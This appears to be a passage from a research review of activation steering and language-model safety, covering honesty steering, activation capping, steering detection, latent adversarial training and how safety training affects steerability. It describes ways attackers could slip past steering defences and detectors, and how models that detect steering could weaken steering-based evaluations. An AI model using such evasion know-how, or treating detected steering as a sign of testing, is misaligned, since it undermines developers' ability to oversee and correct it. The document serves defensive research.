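Preventative steering for hallucination made all three models much safer but did little to prevent hallucination itself. For sycophancy, the changes were small and went in different directions. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points as the coefficient changed, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed these effects.

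The large drops start from a high baseline, because training on the hallucination data had itself weakened refusal. Without steering, Llama's ASR was 61% after training on that data, compared with 8% after training on the sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues suggest that preventative steering mostly counteracted this damage. That is plausible, since data full of confident invented answers may train a model to answer everything, and adding the vector during training could produce that tendency with less change to the weights. Tang and colleagues don't give an ASR for the models before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether steering left them safer than they began or only offset part of the damage.

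The results also depended on the safety test. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering against sycophancy left the HarmBench rate unchanged and slightly lowered the StrongREJECT score, but unsafe compliance on XSTest, which includes short unsafe questions, rose from 42% to 59%. After steering against hallucination, HarmBench rates in the two Qwen models were close to zero, while XSTest compliance levelled off at about 25 to 30% in the smaller model and 37 to 43% in the larger.

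Each result comes from a single training run, so the small changes are hard to trust. Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9% is the only increase on HarmBench, and a second run might not repeat it. The audit also covers a weaker treatment than Chen and Arditi's. They steered at every layer and brought hallucination back to its starting level. Steering at one layer left the trait at 70% or more in all three models. A treatment strong enough to prevent the trait could affect refusal more, or differently.

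Tang and colleagues did not measure refusal under run-time subtraction, so the audit can't show which method is safer. Subtraction was better at suppressing the traits, bringing scores below 6% in every model, but they applied it to the original models, which showed far less of the traits to begin with. Subtraction also reduced the coherence of Llama's answers to 40% in the hallucination test. Separately, Siu and colleagues found that steering against hallucination at run time left Llama-3.1-8B partly jailbroken, which is evidence that such steering can weaken refusal.

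Other interventions during training have side effects that standard tests would miss. Nadaf prevented emergent misalignment by removing persona directions from a model's activations during fine-tuning, but this also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. A second method, restricting how the weights could change along those directions, reduced misalignment, but the model's score for portraying a capable villain on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50. With an equal restriction on random directions, the score was 9.56. Subtracting the persona part of the weight change after training didn't reduce misalignment, perhaps because that part made up only 0.3% of the change.

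### Repairing honesty

Herbster and colleagues tried to restore a single trait, honesty, instead of a whole character. They wrote scenarios in which a user asked the model about a mistake it had made in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review. One version of the system prompt ended by telling the model to report truthfully, and the other by telling it to deflect. They trained a probe on the activations from 50 such pairs, which gave them an honesty direction and a boundary between honest and dishonest activations.

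They compared ordinary steering with two methods that change only activations on the dishonest side of the boundary. One moves the projection to a fixed target among the honest activations. The other reflects it across the boundary, so activations farther from the boundary move more. The table compares these methods with capping, using a boundary (or floor) of 5 and a target of 8.

| Projection before | Capping | Fixed target | Reflection |
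|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The reflection can also be stronger than this, carrying the activation past its mirror image.

In Llama 3.3 70B, the honesty score was about 93 out of 100 under the honest prompt and about 23 under a prompt to deflect. The three kinds of steering raised the lower score to between 62 and 77 while the text stayed coherent. The effect lasted through five-turn conversations. Ordinary steering made the model repeat itself more as a conversation went on, and reflection increased repetition the least.

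The methods differed more in their side effects. Ordinary steering lowered scores on all three capability tests. Steering to a fixed target also lowered them when the researchers steered Llama towards honesty, because activations from innocent prompts often fell near or below the boundary. The method classified these activations as dishonest and moved them all the way to the target. Reflection did the least damage because it barely moves activations close to the boundary. The same is true of capping, which may be why Lu and colleagues' models lost so little capability even with a fairly high floor.

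Herbster and colleagues then used the same honesty direction in situations it wasn't built for. On MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie, the fixed target raised Llama's honesty from 53.6% to 81.2%. In the game *Among Us*, where "impostors" win by deceiving the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95%. An AI investigator also used this steering to look for behaviour that fine-tuned models had learned to hide, and found it 80 to 90% of the time, compared with about 40% with an earlier honesty-steering tool.

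The case closest to persona repair is a Llama model that became broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Its MASK score had fallen from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised the score to 79.4% with the fixed target and 74.6% with reflection, even though the direction came from the model before the harmful training. Steering also reduced the rate of misaligned answers from about 41%, but it remained above 20%.

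Steering therefore made this model more honest than it had been before the harmful training, but it only partly restored the model's old character and did not make it well behaved. Herbster and colleagues leave testing refusal of harmful requests to future work, so an operator can't assume that honesty steering would protect refusal.

### Attackers who know about the defence

The jailbreaks in the capping experiment came from an existing dataset and weren't written to defeat capping. A harder test would let attackers adjust their prompts until they got past it. No one seems to have published such a test, but studies of related defences suggest what the results might be.

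Capping does nothing when the projection is above τ, so it leaves (7, 4) from the earlier example unchanged, whatever the second coordinate represents. An attacker could therefore look for a prompt that keeps the model close to its assistant character while it gives harmful help, for instance by presenting the request as routine professional work. Lu and colleagues found that activations near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, but their prompts weren't designed to keep activations there. A jailbreak also doesn't need a persona. In the roleplay prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues broke into parts, the persona contributed less to harmful compliance than the scenario or the output instructions.

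*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) shows that defences which intervene only when an activation crosses a threshold can miss a harmful context that looks benign from the start. The study also tested AlphaSteer, which steers models towards refusal. AlphaSteer stopped every attempt in four of five types of attack, but in the fifth, where attackers wrote the opening of the model's answer, half of the attempts succeeded against the Mistral and Llama models. The study made only 40 attempts of that type per model, but the contrast is too large to be chance.

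A steering defence can survive some adaptive attacks. *CounterSteer* (2026) uses steering against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. In its tests, an attacker could try up to 48 framings of each attack on the defended system. The defence still prevented attackers from hijacking the model's tools, though mildly worded instructions could still alter details of what the model did with those tools. Capping would need a similar test, with attacks tuned against the capped model.

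Capping also protects a model only while whoever runs the model applies it. A company can cap a chatbot it hosts, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the cap out or steer the model along another direction that the cap doesn't cover.

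## Can training make a model resist steering?

A defence trained into the weights would come with every copy of a model, unlike activation capping. A trained model might detect steering, undo its effect partway through an answer, or keep refusing harmful requests while still being steered. Researchers have had the most success training models to detect steering, but those models did not become harder to steer.

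### Noticing a push

Some models can detect steering without being trained to. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common test. Researchers ask the model to talk about a word, record the model's activation, and subtract the average activation for other words to get a vector. They then add this vector to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detects an injected thought, and sometimes it does.

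In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of such vectors at a coefficient of 2 and made no false reports. Removing its refusal direction raised detection to 63.8% and false reports to 7.3% of trials without a vector. One possible reason is that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, so they may deny noticing a push even when it has left a detectable trace.

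The trace a push leaves in a model's activations can be easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences and altered its activations on one of them, using a push four times the typical activation length. Early in pretraining, a linear probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance (11.1%). In the finished base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The probe beat chance even when the network's weights were still random. A model that locates a push may be reading an obvious signal, which doesn't require broad insight into itself.

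### Training models to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect steering reliably. They made contrastive activation addition (CAA) vectors for 500 concepts and added them about two-thirds of the way through each model, at the last token of a prompt asking about injected thoughts. The model had to say whether there was a vector and name the concept. Some examples had no vector, and others had a random one that the model had to ignore. They mixed in an equal amount of ordinary instruction data to preserve the model's other abilities, and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the weights.

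The trained models detected between 43.3% and 95.5% of the vectors for 121 new concepts and made no false reports when there was no vector. To see whether detection helped the models resist, Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions. The last two columns of the table show how often the model gave the intended wrong answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

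| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Steered to wrong answer before | Steered to wrong answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Steering succeeded more often in every trained model than in its original version, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. Part of the increase arose because the original models gave incoherent answers, which don't count as the chosen wrong answer. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent at that strength, so more of their answers could count.

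Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that learning to detect steering may itself make a model easier to steer, because Gemma detected steering well and had the largest increase in susceptibility to it. Results from the other models give this little support. Qwen 2.5 32B detected more vectors than Gemma but had about half the increase, and Qwen 2.5 7B detected 85.5% but became hardly any easier to steer. Training also damaged Gemma the most, lowering its MMLU score from 73.9% to 51.1% and its score on school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. This general damage could explain Gemma's large increase at least as well as detection.

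The detectors also worked poorly on vectors that pointed in a different direction from CAA's. Gemma's detector caught 64% to 96% of vectors from methods that gave roughly the same direction as CAA, but at most 9% from methods whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with CAA's. An attacker could therefore avoid detection by using a method of the second kind. Fonseca Rivera and Africa did not test personality vectors.

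### Why did detection training weaken refusal?

Fonseca Rivera and Africa also steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards complying with 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. They used pattern matching to classify each response as a refusal or compliance.

| Steering coefficient | Original model complied | Detection-trained model complied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% |
| 8 | 4% | 37% |
| 16 | 13% | 49% |
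| 32 | 19% | 55% |

The trained model was less safe at every steering strength, mainly because its refusals were already weaker before any steering. In the simple model of refusal used earlier, where the chance of compliance is 1/(1 + eˢ), the strongest push lowered the original model's margin s by about 3.1 and the trained model's by about 1.4. The 3.1 is rough because the original model's 1% compliance rate before steering comes from a single response, but its drop would still be larger than the trained model's if the true rate were 3%.

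Fonseca Rivera and Africa give two reasons why detection didn't protect the models. One is that detection and answering use different pathways. In Gemma, later layers gradually turned different concept vectors towards one shared direction, which produced the report that something was there. This didn't remove the push from the calculation of the answer.

The second reason is that even light fine-tuning can erode refusal, as earlier researchers had found with harmless data. This fits the rise in compliance from 1% to 23%, which occurred without steering. But the experiment compares the trained model only with the original, so it can't separate the effect of learning to detect vectors from that of any fine-tuning of the same size. A useful control would be a second copy of the original trained on the same prompts and ordinary instructions, but with no vectors to detect. If that copy also complied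 with about 23% of the requests, learning to detect vectors would not explain the rise.

### Recovering in mid-answer

A model might also go wrong under steering and then correct itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) looked for this in five Llama and Gemma models. They asked the models to explain everyday and technical subjects while boosting an unrelated sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature at every token of the answer. For each feature, they chose a strength at which first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. A judge model then looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt separately.

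Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved in fewer than 1%. In one example, the researchers asked Llama how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began by discussing standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a reasonable explanation that still included an irrelevant law from optics. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart, so the steering was causing the restarts.

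Off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, so the restarts don't show that the model detected the steering itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered model's, so continued steering made correction harder.

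Why the model stays on topic after a correction is harder to explain. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after a natural correction. Having on-topic text to continue from therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction might account for the rest, or the model might have some internal way of countering the steering.

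Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. McKenzie and colleagues did not steer this model during training, and doing so might have taught it more.

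All of these pushes took the answer off topic, which left a visible mistake in the text. If a push towards conscientiousness makes a model answer a harmful request, the answer stays on topic, so the model may have nothing to correct. McKenzie and colleagues list steering towards harmful content as an open question.

### Training against pushes

A more direct approach is to push the model's activations during training and reward it for behaving well anyway. Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues developed this in 2024 as latent adversarial training. For each example, an inner search finds the change in activations that most increases the chance of bad behaviour. The weights then change to make the desired response more likely despite it. With h for the activation, δ for the push, θ for the weights and L for the error on the desired response, training looks for

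min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, h + δ) ]

where ε is the greatest length allowed for the push. Gradient descent chooses the push separately for each example, so it can be much more damaging than a random vector of the same length.

Circuit breakers, another method from 2024, train a model so that its activations turn towards unrelated directions when it starts to produce harmful content. The training also keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values. A jailbroken model then tends to produce nonsense instead of useful instructions.

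Latent adversarial training usually needs thousands of harmful requests. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with 66 statements from personality questionnaires, none of them a harmful request. The statements concern low conscientiousness, low agreeableness and emotional instability. The model learns to answer statements such as "I insult people" with "I do not agree with this statement", while the inner search pushes its activations towards agreeing.

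This training cut Qwen3-8B's attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench to almost zero within 30 steps, for plain requests and five kinds of jailbreak. Two of the jailbreak methods could use the trained model's gradients to improve their prompts. With the same settings, eight steps reduced Mistral-7B's ASR on plain requests from 79% to 33%, and reduced it by more on most jailbreaks.

A model that refuses everything would also score well, so Merzouk and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen on 1,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original refused 53% of them, the version trained with their method refused 66%, and a version given standard latent adversarial training refused 99%.

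It is less clear that the personality traits themselves made the model safer. Merzouk and colleagues also trained models on shuffled answers, on traits unrelated to safety, and on reversed answers, which taught the model to agree that it insults people. All three could eventually lower the attack success rate too, but with severe losses in general knowledge. The right traits and answers seem to matter mostly for keeping the model capable, while much of the drop in attack success rate may come simply from training the model while it is being steered.

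These tests used prompts, so they don't show that the model resists steering. The protection also may not extend to the personality pushes that weakened refusal most, for two reasons. First, the inner search pushes the model towards being careless and unkind, but the most dangerous push on Llama-3.1-8B was towards conscientiousness and agreeableness. Second, the pushes may have been weak in some models, because ε was 6 for all of them. That is about 64% of the length of a typical mid-layer activation in Llama-3.1-8B, but only about 2% in Qwen2.5-7B. If Qwen3-8B has similarly long activations, training may have prepared it only for small pushes. Repeating the *Persona Non Grata* experiment on the trained models, at several relative strengths, would test both concerns.

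Building control into a model during pretraining doesn't guarantee that it will resist steering either. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining makes it easier to control by concept. Subtracting the concept's direction from the model's activations weakened this built-in control about as much as it weakened ordinary steering.

### What each training stage adds

The developers of the OLMo models release copies from each stage of training, so researchers can look for resistance as it develops. Pretraining is followed by supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, and then reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 also has two branches, Instruct for ordinary chat and Think for reasoning.

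Most of the improvement in safety without steering comes from supervised fine-tuning. According to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the base version of OLMo 3 7B gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in one test. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 3.0% in the Instruct branch and 8.9% in the Think branch. DPO raised both rates, and the finished models had rates of 3.9% (Instruct) and 7.6% (Think).

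*AntiPaSTO* (2026) steered the same family towards and away from honesty and found the Instruct models harder to steer than the Think models at matching stages. It suggests that safety training teaches Instruct models to detect and block attempts to override their persona. The base model doesn't fit this explanation well, because it had no safety training but got a steering score of 0, lower than any Think model. It may have been unable to follow the test's instructions, so a low score need not mean resistance. The Think models' scores went from 4.2 to 1.2 to 6.4 across the three stages, so something other than safety training can also change scores a great deal.

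Refusal may even become easier to remove as training continues. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared stages of a small OLMo 2 model. The base version rarely refused, while every later version refused nearly all harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction had a much smaller effect after supervised fine-tuning than after the later stages. Labunets warns that the change can't be attributed to a particular stage, because the stages differ in data, objectives and order.

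Labunets then ran a more controlled experiment, training copies of the finished model to refuse ordinary chemistry questions with more or less varied openings. Among copies that refused about equally often, removing a single direction had less effect on those trained with more varied openings. Repetitive refusals may therefore be one reason refusal is so easy to remove. Varying the openings is still a limited defence, because the experiment did not test removing several directions at once.

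A model's ability to detect steering seems to depend on DPO, at least for yes-or-no questions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that the supervised version of OLMo 3.1 32B claimed to detect a vector more often when there wasn't one than when there was. After DPO, false claims almost disappeared, and correct detections exceeded them by 9.8 points. The researchers then trained two new copies of the supervised version. In the copy trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs of answers, correct detections exceeded false claims by 14.4 points. In the copy trained to imitate only the better answer in each pair, false claims exceeded correct detections by 13.5 points. Because both copies started from the same model, this is much better evidence for the effect of DPO than a comparison of released models.

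### Comparing a model before and after safety training

Showing that safety training causes resistance to steering requires the same kind of comparison. Two models could differ in resistance because of their pretraining, their activation lengths or the steering vectors used. Measuring only a safety-trained model, as in the PERSONA experiments, can't show whether it was easier to steer before that training.

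Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, came closer. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse in three ways: by imitating example answers, by imitating answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and by learning from preferred and rejected answers (ORPO). ORPO was usually the most effective. On 2,000 jailbreak prompts, it lowered Gemma's attack success rate from 59.1% to 3.4%, while plain imitation lowered it to 44.2% and imitation with reasoning to 38.6%. ORPO also used a different set of prompts, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

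The effect of steering also depended on the training method. Pushing Gemma towards refusal at its most responsive layers lowered its attack success rate (ASR) by 8 points after plain imitation and by 18.8 points after training with reasoning. But most of these pushes were towards refusal, so they don't show whether training protects a model from a push the other way. In one exception, Nguyen and colleagues steered the ORPO version of Gemma away from refusal. It then refused 20.4% of harmless requests instead of 31.2%, and its ASR rose only slightly.

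That could be a sign of resistance, or the push could have been too weak to do more. Nguyen and colleagues used coefficients of up to 20, and Gemma-2-9B's mid-layer activations are about 400 units long. They also found that steering ruined Llama's accuracy on general knowledge but not Gemma's, which they attribute to an overlap between safety and general abilities in Llama. But Llama's activations are about 43 times shorter than Gemma's, so unless the vectors were scaled to match, Llama received a far stronger push relative to its activations.

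A better experiment would train two copies of a model that already follows instructions. One would learn to refuse harmful requests, and the other would get the same amount of training on harmless material. Researchers would then steer both copies along persona directions and random ones, at several relative strengths, and check that each push changed both copies' personalities equally. Plotting the attack success rate at every strength would help distinguish a model that starts out safer from one that steering affects less.

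### Harder to attack, harder to correct

If training did produce a model that resists steering, its developers would have trouble steering it too. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish helpful steering from hostile steering, so the ability to recover from an attack could also undo steering towards honesty. Evaluators who rely on steering to estimate how often a model gives very rare harmful answers would also need many more samples from a resistant model.

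Detection could make evaluations less reliable even if the model doesn't resist steering. A model that detects a push meant to make it less aware of being tested might treat the push as evidence of a test. Fonseca Rivera and Africa warn that evaluations based on steering may therefore be reliable for only a limited time. Their models reported vectors when asked, but the experiments don't show that detecting a vector changed a model's behaviour.

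Spreading refusal across many parts of a model should make it difficult to disable, and Nguyen and colleagues consider this spread desirable. But it can also make small corrections harder. In the version of Gemma trained by plain imitation, many parts contributed about equally to refusal, and steering a single attention head barely reduced the attack success rate. None of their training methods produced a model that combined widely distributed refusal, abilities that survived steering towards safety, and safety behaviour that small edits could correct.

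The value of resistance to steering depends on who can access the model's activations. If a company hosts its model, outsiders can't steer it, so training it to resist would make the company lose a testing tool without blocking an attack they could make. If the weights are open, attackers who can steer the model can also fine-tune it to weaken its refusals. The stronger reason to train against steering is that it may also protect against jailbreak prompts, which anyone can send. A developer could keep an earlier, more steerable copy for experiments, but its behaviour under steering might not match the deployed model's.
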